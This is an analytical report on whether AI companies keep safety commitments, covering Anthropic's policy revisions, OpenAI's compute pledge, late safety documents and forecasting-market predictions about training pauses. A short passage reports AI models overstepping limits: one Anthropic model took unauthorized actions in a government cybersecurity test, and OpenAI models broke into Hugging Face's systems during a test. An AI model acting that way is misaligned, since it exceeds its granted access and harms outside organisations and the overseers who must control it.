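Most of the critics don't argue that Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks the old policy was obviously unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he also thinks people should be held to account for breaking promises, even bad ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), agrees and argues that Anthropic has made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other.

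The critics' case rests on what Anthropic led people to believe. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. At various events, employees also said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. When someone complained online that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, quoted the bold sentence and called the complaint lazy. Hubinger later said the comment was about where the policy drew its lines and did not mean that Anthropic would never move them.

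Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks Anthropic gained from this impression. The company and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict laws. He adds that a commitment is only useful if people can rely on it when circumstances turn unfavorable.

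Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, conceded that the first version and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgment. But Thomas noted that no version made clear what a "commitment" was in a document that everyone expected to change.

The two sides agree on most of the facts but dispute whether a published right to revise a promise excuses a company that uses it. Anthropic followed its own procedure and changed the text before reaching a threshold where it would have had to either pause or break its word. That is a good defense against the charge of violating the policy, but a weaker one against the charge of misleading people. The exception for reckless rivals did not cover the change, since Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it feared had not arisen. Anthropic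 relied instead on its general power to rewrite the text, and in 2023 it had told readers to expect mostly incremental changes.

This dispute also makes wishful thinking hard to identify, because someone who expected Anthropic to pause may have wanted it to, but may also have believed what its employees said.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, its eighth revision in less than three years, or about one every four months. Recent changes have both tightened and loosened it. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July, it cut the required readership of the full reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. A forecaster asked about a promise due in a year should expect the company to have changed the surrounding text by then, and possibly the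 promise too.

### OpenAI's compute pledge and its framework

OpenAI made a promise in July 2023 that sounded easier to check. It set up a team to work on superalignment, its name for the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced that they were leaving. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never provided anything close to 20%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it, but did not mention the 20%.

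Even this pledge was less precise than it looked. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, the pledge would amount to only 2% of it. The four-year period also doesn't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could have provided most of the computing power late in the period, and it could argue that alignment research elsewhere in the company counts. But OpenAI disbanded the team without saying how it would still meet the pledge, so the most natural judgment is that OpenAI broke it. That judgment rests on anonymous accounts, because OpenAI never published figures that would let outsiders check.

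OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The company promised not to release a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, and not to develop one further if its risk remained "critical". In April 2025 it added an exception much like Anthropic's, allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk under the framework and said it would address persuasion through other policies.

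OpenAI changed the rule before any of its models had reached the "high" level, so it had not yet had to apply it. In July 2025 it treated a new product, ChatGPT agent, as highly capable in biology and applied the safeguards its framework required. It did this as a precaution, without proof that the model was that dangerous, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4. A forecaster who expected OpenAI to avoid its own rules because of the new exception would have been too pessimistic in this case.

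### Late documents from Google and xAI

Google had promised to report on powerful new models, and it postponed doing so for Gemini 2.5 Pro by reinterpreting the promise without changing its wording. It released the model without a model card and called the release experimental. A company that decides when a model counts as released has some of the same freedom as one that can rewrite its policy, and a forecaster can't detect a change in interpretation by comparing two versions of the policy.

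xAI missed a deadline that it had set for itself. Its draft framework of February 2025 applied to future models that it was not yet developing, and it promised a revised version within three months, by May 10. The date passed without any public explanation from the company. xAI published the final framework on August 20, more than three months late and several weeks after it had released Grok 4.

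Both companies eventually published something, so these cases are easier to classify than the pause commitment, as long as the forecast question names a date.

### Pauses that no threshold triggered

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training, which few people had expected from their frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, took unauthorized actions during a British government cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*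 (2026).

Both companies were reacting to embarrassing incidents, and Nolan does not link either pause to a capability threshold. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

Anthropic's next delay is stronger evidence that a company will slow down voluntarily, because no incident prompted it. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The delay would last at least six weeks and give the company time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*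 (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as the sequel to one from September that called for a slowdown.

The delay was a real sacrifice for Anthropic. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

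Amodei did not cite any trigger in the Responsible Scaling Policy or claim the clear lead that would have obliged Anthropic to delay under the 2026 version. In April, Anthropic had added a sentence to the policy saying that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where no listed commitment required it. The decision fits that sentence, but Anthropic could hardly have broken a promise only to consider pausing.

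By November, Anthropic had slowed down on its own, so someone who concluded in February that it never would, because it no longer promised to, would have been wrong. Mowshowitz had offered to admit a mistake if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost, and people could reasonably disagree about whether six weeks is enough. The delay is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic keeps promises, because the company chose its own standard and how long to wait, and it can decide for itself in January whether it has done enough.

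### Kept, late, revised or broken

A count of promises should exclude the 2026 pauses, because no promise required them. The other cases fall into four groups. In the "revised" group, the company changed the promise before it applied.

| Promise | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: stricter safeguards for any model it can't show to be below the weapons threshold | On release, May 2025 | Activated for Opus 4, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard | Kept |
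| OpenAI: safeguards for a model with high biological capability | On release, July 2025 | Applied to ChatGPT agent | Kept |
| Google: safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | On release, March 25, 2025 | Published 22 days later | Late |
| xAI: final safety framework | May 10, 2025 | Published August 20, 2025 | Late |
| Anthropic: define the next level's tests before building models that need ASL-3 | Before training such a model | Dropped in March 2025 | Revised, possibly too late |
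| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Whenever that happened | Dropped in February 2026 | Revised; critics say broken |
| OpenAI: no release of high-risk models without adequate safeguards, whatever rivals do | Whenever a model reached that level | Exception added in April 2025 | Revised |
| OpenAI: 20% of its 2023 computing power for superalignment | By July 2027 | Team disbanded in May 2024, reportedly far short of 20% | Broken |

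These eight cases are known because they attracted attention, so their proportions are not a base rate. Still, both kept promises required safeguards that the company could finish before releasing the model. Anthropic's promise to pause would have mattered most when the safeguards were out of reach, and Anthropic withdrew it once its leaders expected that to happen soon. This suggests that a forecaster asked whether a company will pause should first estimate whether its safeguards will be ready. If they probably won't be, the company may be at least as likely to change the promise as to keep it.

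## What was predicted about AI commitments and what happened

No study has compared forecasters' values with their accuracy on AI commitments, so the evidence consists of scattered recorded predictions. Most come from forecasting sites, whose users rarely say what they hope will happen. Many of these users probably worry about AI risk, but they generally thought companies were unlikely to pause or agree to limits, and through the end of 2025 they were mostly right. In the best-documented disagreement, the person who wanted Anthropic to pause was the one who doubted that it would.

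### A wager on Anthropic's policy

In October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Evan Hubinger and Oliver Habryka argued on the forum LessWrong about whether the policy would ever make the company stop. Hubinger heads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work. They argued over the security measures Anthropic had promised to have in place before it had a model at its third safety level, ASL-3.

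Habryka saw the list as a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it chose. The measures would be expensive, but he couldn't imagine Anthropic wanting to continue scaling and being unable to. He compared the list to OpenAI's plan to use computing power for alignment research while training its next model, and thought it would be misleading to call that plan a commitment to pause.

Hubinger agreed that Anthropic could always resume with enough time and effort. But Anthropic had promised to wait if the model was ready before the security measures were. Hubinger thought there was a "reasonable chance" that the commitments would lead to a pause, though he didn't know whether Anthropic would announce one. He suggested a prediction market on the question, and Habryka opened one.

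According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a pause. He therefore doubted an outcome he would probably have welcomed. Hubinger's wishes are less clear. He had argued publicly for policies like the RSP, partly because they could block scaling until companies solved certain safety problems, and he worked for Anthropic, which had made the promise. Either his advocacy or his job could have raised his expectations. But he presumably also knew more than Habryka about Anthropic's progress on security, which could have given him good reason to expect a delay.

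Neither of them gave a number in the exchange. Without a pause, Hubinger's signed error would be +0.2 if "reasonable chance" meant 20% and +0.5 if it meant 50%.

### The rule and the price

Habryka opened the market, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them*, on Manifold, where users bet play money and the price serves as the group's probability. Under its rules, he and Hubinger would decide together whether those commitments had caused Anthropic to delay scaling (developing more powerful systems) for at least a month. If they disagreed, they would go down a list of five other people until someone agreed to decide. Holden Karnofsky, third on the list, has since led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, so he would now be judging a promise he helped to withdraw.

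Hubinger asked that the market resolve to "no" only once Anthropic reached its fourth safety level, ASL-4, because a pause over ASL-3 security would remain possible until then. Habryka agreed, but the market could also close earlier if neither of them expected the answer to change.

One user asked how the market would resolve if Anthropic replaced its commitments. Habryka said he would resolve it to "yes" if the new ones seemed roughly "strictly stronger" than the old. If the changes were mixed, he would resolve it to "no", because the original commitments would not really have mattered. Another user worried that Anthropic might pause for a month or two, make a token improvement and carry on. This user would have put the chance at about 5% if the question had required a pause long enough to solve the safety problems properly.

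The Manifold market's price was 35% early on, which made one skeptic on LessWrong wonder whether the commitments were more concrete than they had seemed. The price had fallen to 21% by February 23, 2025, and to 11% by October 14, with 29 traders on both dates. On April 1, 2026, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* put it at about 0%.

The price fell by about half between February and October. In that time, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and announced no pause. The fall made sense, because the most likely occasion for a pause had passed. But the number of traders hadn't grown, so the price may reflect the opinions of the few people still paying attention.

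The April figure is a market price, not a formal resolution. Hubinger and Habryka could have left the market open until Anthropic reached ASL-4, and Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 and found it below that level. But the February 2026 revision of the RSP practically settled the question. It turned some commitments into recommendations, as Williams and Freund note, so the new set was not strictly stronger than the old. Habryka had said that the answer would be no in that case.

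Anthropic's delay of November 2026 does not seem to count as the pause Hubinger had in mind, because under the rule the commitments of October 2023 had to cause the delay. It is similar in other ways: it is due to last more than a month, and Amodei gave the security of the model weights as one of two main reasons. But in the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that Anthropic had recently decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The company made that decision after it had dropped its promise to pause.

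Hubinger would have a good claim to have won a market on whether Anthropic would ever delay training for security, but this market was worded differently. Someone sympathetic to Hubinger could argue that Anthropic would never have made such a decision without three years of planning around the RSP. That may be true, but it would take a very loose reading of the market's wording to count the decision on those grounds.

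### What Hubinger and Habryka said afterward

After Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Hubinger wrote that people should have less faith in the reasoning behind policies like the RSP. He said he had always presented them as a route to regulation, which had become extremely unlikely. This explains why the policy didn't lead to regulation, but not why he had expected the policy itself to lead to a pause.

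Hubinger said in his defense that he had only been describing the policy's text. That fits some of his 2023 comments, but his "reasonable chance" was a forecast of what Anthropic would do. Habryka pointed out that the market he and Hubinger had designed had no exception for a change of policy.

Habryka recalled repeatedly telling people that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security standards before it had to meet them. He thought the required protection against state-backed hackers was unachievable, but many Anthropic employees replied that he lacked the experience to judge. He now counts the episode against Anthropic's ability to judge how hard safety problems are, since computer security should be one of the easier areas to be realistic about.

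Habryka was right that the commitments wouldn't cause a pause, but not quite for the reason he gave in October 2023, when he said Anthropic could simply complete the checklist and continue. But Anthropic narrowed part of the ASL-3 standard just before it applied, and later gave up its unilateral commitment to the harder standards. These events fit his other argument much better, that Anthropic would find its standards too hard and change them. Both arguments lead to the same forecast, even though the measures are easy in the first and nearly impossible in the second, so scoring the forecast by its outcome doesn't show which argument was right.

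### Would the companies promise anything?

Many of the other forecasts are about whether companies will make a promise at all. A forecaster could be far too hopeful about this and still be realistic about whether companies keep their promises.

One of the most hopeful forecasts came from a two-day workshop in spring 2023. Metaculus, a site that collects probability forecasts, held it with the Future of Life Institute, which had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. About 20 professional forecasters and AI experts took part, and an average of five or six answered each question. Their median forecast was a 50% chance that three of the largest AI labs would issue a joint statement before 2027 committing to constrain the development or deployment of capabilities.

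The participants expected less from political leaders. They gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring openness about large training runs. They gave an 8.5% chance that the American president would publicly oppose an AI race by 2025, and a 5% chance that the Chinese president would. Metaculus described the group as "somewhat pessimistic" about coordination between labs, although it had given such coordination an even chance. That description may reflect what the organizers hoped for.

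In May 2023, Metaculus opened a narrower question on whether three or more frontier AI labs would issue a joint statement by the end of 2025 committing to constrain their AI's capabilities (Metaculus, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement committing*, 2023). At one point in 2025, the forecast from 58 people was 10%. By November 2 it was 0.5%, and the question resolved as no (Metaculus, *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*). A copy on Manifold stood at 16% in April 2025, with eight traders, and at 2% in December, with 11.

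This "no" is surprising because the companies promised in Seoul in 2024 not to develop or deploy models that were too risky, which sounds much like the promise in the question. The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, the four companies that counted as frontier labs when the question was written. But the forecast was still only 10% the next year, so forecasters evidently thought the Seoul promise didn't count. They may have thought the question required a limit on capabilities rather than a promise to stop under certain conditions.

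The Seoul promise matters more for the workshop forecast, which also covered limits on deployment. If the promise counts, the 50% forecast was too pessimistic, with a signed error of −0.5. If it doesn't, and no other joint statement qualifies by the end of 2026, the forecast will have been too optimistic, with an error of +0.5.

Optimists would also have been wrong on other questions about new promises. In Metaculus' *Will top institutions participating in the UK's global AI Safety Summit make*, 43 people forecast whether participants at Bletchley Park would make "concrete and meaningful commitments" to advance AI safety, and the answer was no. Someone relying on headlines about the testing agreement there might have expected a yes. In *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies in advance*, RyanBeck (2023) asked how many developers who had published safety policies would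 say before 2025 that they intended to follow the G7's code of conduct for AI, and the answer was one.

A forecasting question that runs until January 1, 2027, is whether the chief executive of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet will commit to specific limits on how autonomously their company's AI systems can act. The forecast was 22% in October 2025 and 10% when Metaculus listed it in 2026.

### Pauses before and after the deadline

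Questions about pauses are closer to the promises in companies' safety frameworks, but they don't measure compliance either. In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models before January*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. The answer was no for all three, but this doesn't show that any of them broke a promise, because a company whose safeguards are ready in time can keep its promise without pausing.

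Another question, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024), opened in March 2024. It would resolve to "yes" if one of these companies announced before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size, for any length of time, for safety reasons. On January 10, 2025, 57 traders on Manifold's copy of the question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, put the chance at 12%. Later that year, 85 Metaculus forecasters put it at 2.5%, and by October the figure was 0.1%. None of the three companies is known to have announced such a pause before the deadline.

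Manifold's prices were higher than the Metaculus forecasts on both questions that appeared on both sites. The dates differ, so changing news may explain part of the gap. The small return from betting against an unlikely event may also contribute. At a price of 12%, a trader who is sure that no company will pause must stake 88 units of play money to win 12, and may wait a year for them. Many traders won't bother, so the price can stay too high even if nobody is hoping for a pause.

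About half a year after the deadline, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training following security incidents. If the deadline had been a year later, a question about pausing *all* large training runs might still have resolved to "no", but the forecasters' 2.5% would have looked much riskier. In January 2025, Manifold traders gave a 16% chance that OpenAI would voluntarily pause capabilities research and development before 2027. If OpenAI's two-week pause counts, they were much too pessimistic. But OpenAI paused only some training, and only after a breach, so a judge could reasonably refuse to count this as a voluntary pause.

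According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026), traders on Polymarket, where people bet real money, gave a 40% chance on October 10 that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month, a scenario people had considered fringe just months earlier. Anthropic's delay began in November, which seems too late to count as a pause by the end of October.

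### The few questions about keeping a promise

Apart from Habryka's market, hardly any of these questions are directly about whether a company will keep a commitment. One concerns a clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. Metaculus shows "no" for 2026 and an 8% chance that OpenAI will trigger the clause by 2031. Forecasters may give a low probability because they think no rival will ever meet the conditions, rather than because they distrust OpenAI.

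Outside testing is a better subject because companies have repeatedly promised it. In *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*, sandman (2025) asked Metaculus users about models released without an outside check for dangerous capabilities. The forecast probability of such a release rose from 51% at one point in 2025 to 60% that October. By June 2026, the figure listed in Metaculus' *AI labs collaborate at least a little on safety in 2030?* was 75%.

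Even a 75% forecast is compatible with companies mostly keeping their promises, because one model without an outside evaluation is enough for a "yes". Suppose companies release ten frontier models in 2029 and each independently has a 90% chance of getting an outside evaluation. The chance that at least one doesn't get one is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Forecasters who say 75% could still expect nearly nine in ten models to be evaluated.

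The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), so it would be a natural place to ask whether promises will be kept. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents results from the panel's ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. These results cover catastrophes, cybercrime, democratic decline and government restrictions, but not whether companies keep their pledges. They compare experts with superforecasters and the public, but don't compare people who favor cooperative governance with people who don't.

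The closest question was whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this a 50% chance by 2030. Some who expected a later restriction argued that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action, so they seem to have had some faith in that restraint.

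Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the order didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecaster who predicted that the government would step in would be right about its willingness to act but would get no credit yet.

### Confidence at the signing

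Politicians who announce a new commitment often sound certain that companies will keep it. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, as saying, "These commitments ensure the world's leading AI companies will provide transparency and accountability". Taken literally, "ensure" would be a 100% forecast for each company. By December 2025, ten of the 16 companies that signed in Seoul had published the safety framework they had promised, so the average signed error of that forecast would be 1 − 10/16, or about +0.38.

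Scoring Sunak this way would be unfair, because he was announcing an agreement that his government had helped arrange and wanted companies to honor. If he had said that a third of the signers would probably miss the deadline, he might have made it easier for them to miss it. He could have privately expected much lower compliance. The agreement also let companies withhold information that was too risky or commercially sensitive to publish, so even full compliance wouldn't have ensured the transparency he described.

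Sunak also had reason for caution, because Politico had reported less than a month earlier that only one of four leading companies had given the British government early access to its models. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, a spokesperson for the government's technology department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who was leading an international report on AI safety, was pleased that so many companies had signed the agreement, and especially liked their promise to halt models that posed extreme risks. But he said the commitments would "obviously" need regulation alongside them. Although he gave no probability either, his statement shows that someone can want a promise kept and publicly praise the companies that made it without relying on them to keep it.

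### Who had said so beforehand?

After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, several critics said they had seen it coming. Some readers asked where they had written this down.

On November 29, 2025, three months before the change, Mikhail Samin published a post whose title called Anthropic untrustworthy unless its governance changed. One LessWrong user said this gave Samin very good standing to say "I told you so". The post is a dated public warning, but a general judgment that a company is untrustworthy doesn't specify which promise it will break or by when, so nobody can calculate a signed error for it. By then, the traders in Habryka's market also thought a pause unlikely, putting it at 11% the month before.

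Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that he had never had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in Anthropic's policy, and asked people to learn from being surprised again that he was "right to call it empty". The same LessWrong user searched, with the help of an AI research tool, for an earlier public statement in which Yudkowsky called the policy empty, and found none. The search did turn up publications from Yudkowsky's institute arguing that tests can't prove an AI system safe, but a policy can be insufficient without being empty.

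Another participant replied that Yudkowsky had clearly made such predictions in 2024, in a long conversation with Anthropic staff at a conference, with more than 30 people in the room. The user who had searched accepted that this was good evidence for the people who were there. Everyone else would have to rely on memories of a conversation two years earlier, without knowing exactly what Yudkowsky predicted or how confident he was. The two ended up close to agreement. Yudkowsky may well have made the prediction, but no one can score it from the public record.

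Yudkowsky also asked readers to count only final outcomes, not unfulfilled promises or possible signs of hope, as evidence against him. This is a sensible precaution against celebrating too early, but without a date for judging the outcome, his followers could dismiss any good news, such as the November delay, as temporary.

Anthropic said its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected, and people also disputed whether anyone had foreseen this problem. A critic replied that people had warned Anthropic about it all along, and another user asked for examples. The critic had thought so at the time but couldn't recall a specific public comment. Another participant found only one example, a recorded conversation in which Anthropic's own Jared Kaplan said that defining tests and thresholds had been surprisingly hard.

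Some doubts were better documented. In 2023, several people wrote under Habryka's market or in the surrounding discussion that the commitments were unlikely to stop Anthropic. Between the Seoul summit and early 2025, a LessWrong reviewer wrote that Anthropic probably wouldn't pause to wait for adequate safeguards. The reviewer added that many Anthropic employees seemed to expect an implausible degree of caution, which would also be unwise given the company's competitors.

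Unlike Habryka, who predicted an outcome he didn't want, this reviewer predicted the one they thought wise. Skeptics can be prone to wishful thinking even though they expect little from companies. Someone who thinks a pause would be harmful, for example, might be glad to conclude that it won't happen.

### The forecasts side by side

The table lists the main predictions and what is known about the forecasters' wishes. It shows more than one figure for forecasts that changed over time.

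| Prediction | Forecaster and known stance | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP security commitments cause a pause of at least a month | Hubinger: Anthropic employee who supported such policies | "Reasonable chance" | No, by the market's rule | No number to score |
| Same | Habryka: wants Anthropic to stop scaling | Doubtful | No | No number to score |
| Same | Manifold traders: unknown | 21% (February 2025), 11% (October 2025) | No | +0.21, +0.11 |
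| Three labs jointly commit to constrain capabilities before 2026 | Metaculus users: unknown | 10% (2025), 0.5% (November 2025) | No | +0.10, +0.005 |
| Same | Manifold traders: unknown | 16% (April 2025) | No | +0.16 |
| Three labs jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | Metaculus workshop: held with a group that had called for a pause | 50% (2023) | Depends on whether Seoul counts | −0.5 or +0.5 |
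| A leading lab announces a pause in all large training runs before 2026 | Manifold traders: unknown | 12% (January 2025) | None known | +0.12 |
| Same | Metaculus users: unknown | 2.5% (2025) | None known | +0.025 |
| Seoul signers publish safety frameworks | Sunak: helped to arrange the agreement | "Ensure", read as 100% | 10 of 16 by December 2025 | +0.38 on average |
| Anthropic proves untrustworthy | Samin: critic of Anthropic | Warning without a number | Dropped its pause promise in February 2026 | No number to score |
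| The RSP proves empty | Yudkowsky: critic of AI companies | No public forecast found | Disputed | No number to score |

Nearly all the errors with a definite sign are positive, but this is not evidence of wishful thinking. When an event doesn't happen, any forecast above zero has a positive error, even if the forecaster judged the odds perfectly. Testing for wishful thinking would require checking whether the forecasts were calibrated, and there are too few events here to do that.

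The site forecasts in the table concern only three separate events: a pause under the RSP, a joint statement, and an announced pause in large training runs. If the true chances were 21%, 10% and 2.5%, and the events were independent, the chance that none would happen was 0.79 × 0.90 × 0.975, or about 69%. Three noes are therefore the most likely result even if the forecasts were well calibrated. The forecasts average about 11%, and at that level it would take 26 independent noes in a row for the probability of such a run to fall below the usual 5% threshold.

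The events weren't independent either, since all three depended on whether a few competing companies were willing to slow down. The errors also depend on when the forecasts were made. The Metaculus error for the joint statement falls from 0.10 to 0.005 if one uses the November forecast, made when companies had only two months left to act. A fair comparison would use forecasts made equally long before each deadline.

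These cases are also hand-picked. People remember the dispute over the RSP because Anthropic changed its policy, and they would probably have paid less attention to the forecasts if it hadn't. Most of the questions are about dramatic events such as pauses, whereas many of the promises companies have kept are about routine work such as describing what a model can do. Forecasters might be realistic about pauses and still overestimate or underestimate how often companies keep routine promises.

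The stance column is the biggest obstacle to telling whether the forecasts reflect wishful thinking. Nobody knows what the forecasters wanted for any forecast with a definite numerical error, except the one invented for Sunak. There is some evidence of what Hubinger and Habryka wanted, but neither gave a probability.

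## Telling desire apart from other causes of wrong forecasts

In the earlier example, supporters of cooperative governance forecast 75% and everyone else forecast 65%. Desire could explain the 10-point gap, but so could several other causes. Most of these would leave different patterns in the data that a researcher could look for. The cheapest part of such a study needs about 200 people and could be finished before any company's deadline.

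### Different facts, or different readings of the same facts

Supporters may know different facts from other forecasters. Someone who has read about the safeguards Anthropic activated in May 2025 will reasonably give a different forecast from someone who has read about the promise to pause that it dropped in February 2026. A general quiz on AI policy wouldn't correct for this. Krizan and Windschitl give the example of two voters, one who has learned that a candidate is thoughtful and another who has learned that the same candidate is impetuous. Each knows one fact, but those facts shift their preferences and expectations in opposite directions. A quiz about AI promises should therefore score encouraging and discouraging facts separately. If the gap in forecasts disappears among people who know the same facts, or after everyone reads the same file on the company, desire isn't needed to explain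 it.

If the gap remains after forecasters read the same file, that still doesn't prove desire caused it. People who start with different beliefs ought to react differently to new evidence. Someone with good reasons to trust Google, for example, should give less weight to an anonymous complaint about it. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, propose a test based on the order in which people receive information. For a person who only weighs evidence, the order shouldn't matter. But a person who learns early which conclusion would be welcome may read everything afterward with that conclusion in mind.

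Little and Nunnari ran experiments on American ballot propositions. In one, they told people which party tended to support a proposition, either before or after showing them a reason for or against it. The endorsements strongly influenced people, but no more when they came first. In another experiment, they randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. People who learned their side only after reading the evidence were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition if assigned to defend it than if assigned to attack it. Among those who knew their side from the beginning, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari suggest that politicians and activists, who spend their time arguing, may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. If that is right, supporters who campaign for AI agreements should be more biased than supporters who merely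 like the idea.

Researchers can also separate the effect of a wish from that of an earlier belief by studying people in whom the two conflict. Before the 2016 US presidential election, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay recruited about as many people who expected their preferred candidate to lose as people who expected a win (*The Heart Trumps the Head*, 2017). They showed each person polling results that pointed to a victory for either Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton. People shifted their forecasts further toward the polls when the polls favored the candidate they wanted, whichever candidate they had expected to win. The shifts were small. Among the 370 people who were not very confident at first, the median shift was about 3 points on a 100-point scale after welcome polls and less than 1 point after unwelcome ones.

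The same approach would suit AI promises, because some people want companies to comply but doubt that they will. The French safety group that complained about the Paris Call's lack of enforcement probably has many such members. If these people respond more to good news about a company than to bad news of similar strength, their earlier doubts can't explain the difference. However, the researcher would still have measured their wishes rather than assigned them.

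### Insiders and encouragers

Executives and officials who can influence the result have good reason to be hopeful, but only about the promises they can affect, and companies should keep those promises more often than outsiders expect. Desire, by contrast, should also raise forecasts for promises the forecaster can't affect. The simplest precaution is to ask participants whether they work for a company, government or campaign that could affect the result, and to estimate the effect of desire among those who don't. Simmons and Massey chose football for their experiment partly because fans can't change the score. They warn that people with some control may state high forecasts to motivate themselves, without quite believing them.

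People may also state high forecasts to motivate others or to win support. Governments seem to do this with their budgets. Frankel and Schreger, cited in an early draft of Kay and colleagues' study of economists, found that European governments' forecasts were too optimistic, especially when the deficit was close to the EU's limit of 3% of GDP. Private forecasters were less prone to this. A finance ministry near the limit has the most to gain from publishing an optimistic forecast, but also the most reason to hope that the forecast is right.

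Supporters of a commitment may give optimistic forecasts to encourage companies to keep it, even if their desire to see it kept hasn't biased their beliefs. A researcher can test for this by telling a random half of participants that their forecasts will appear under their names and promising the other half anonymity. If supporters are more optimistic only when they expect an audience, they are probably trying to encourage the companies.

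Researchers can also use bets to check whether a forecast is sincere. If a supporter says there is an 80% chance that Nvidia will comply, the researcher can offer a choice between $20 if Nvidia complies and $20 if a computer draws a random number from 1 to 100 and gets 80 or lower. Someone who believes the 80% should find the two offers about equally good, while someone who privately thinks 60% should choose the random draw. Simmons and Massey cite a 2008 study by Williams and Gilovich in which people were as willing to bet on their own optimistic beliefs as on gambles with the same odds. This suggests that at least some optimism is sincere, though the people in that study weren't trying to hold companies to a public pledge.

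### What the promise meant and what happened next

Two people can agree on everything a company will do and still disagree about whether it will keep its promise if they interpret it differently. The companies that made commitments to the White House kept 18% of them by a strict count and 76% by a lenient one, so a critic who had forecast 18% and a supporter who had forecast 76% could both have been right. A researcher could test how much of the gap between supporters' and critics' forecasts comes from interpretation by giving half of the participants only the company's wording and the other half detailed resolution criteria. If supporters had been reading the promise loosely, the gap should be smaller in the second group.

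Even if supporters forecast that a commitment will be kept because they read its wording loosely, desire might explain the loose reading. A researcher could check this by asking the same people to judge a past case with similar wording in an industry they don't care about, such as a furniture maker that published a promised report 22 days late. If supporters are lenient there too, they probably read commitments loosely whatever outcome they want.

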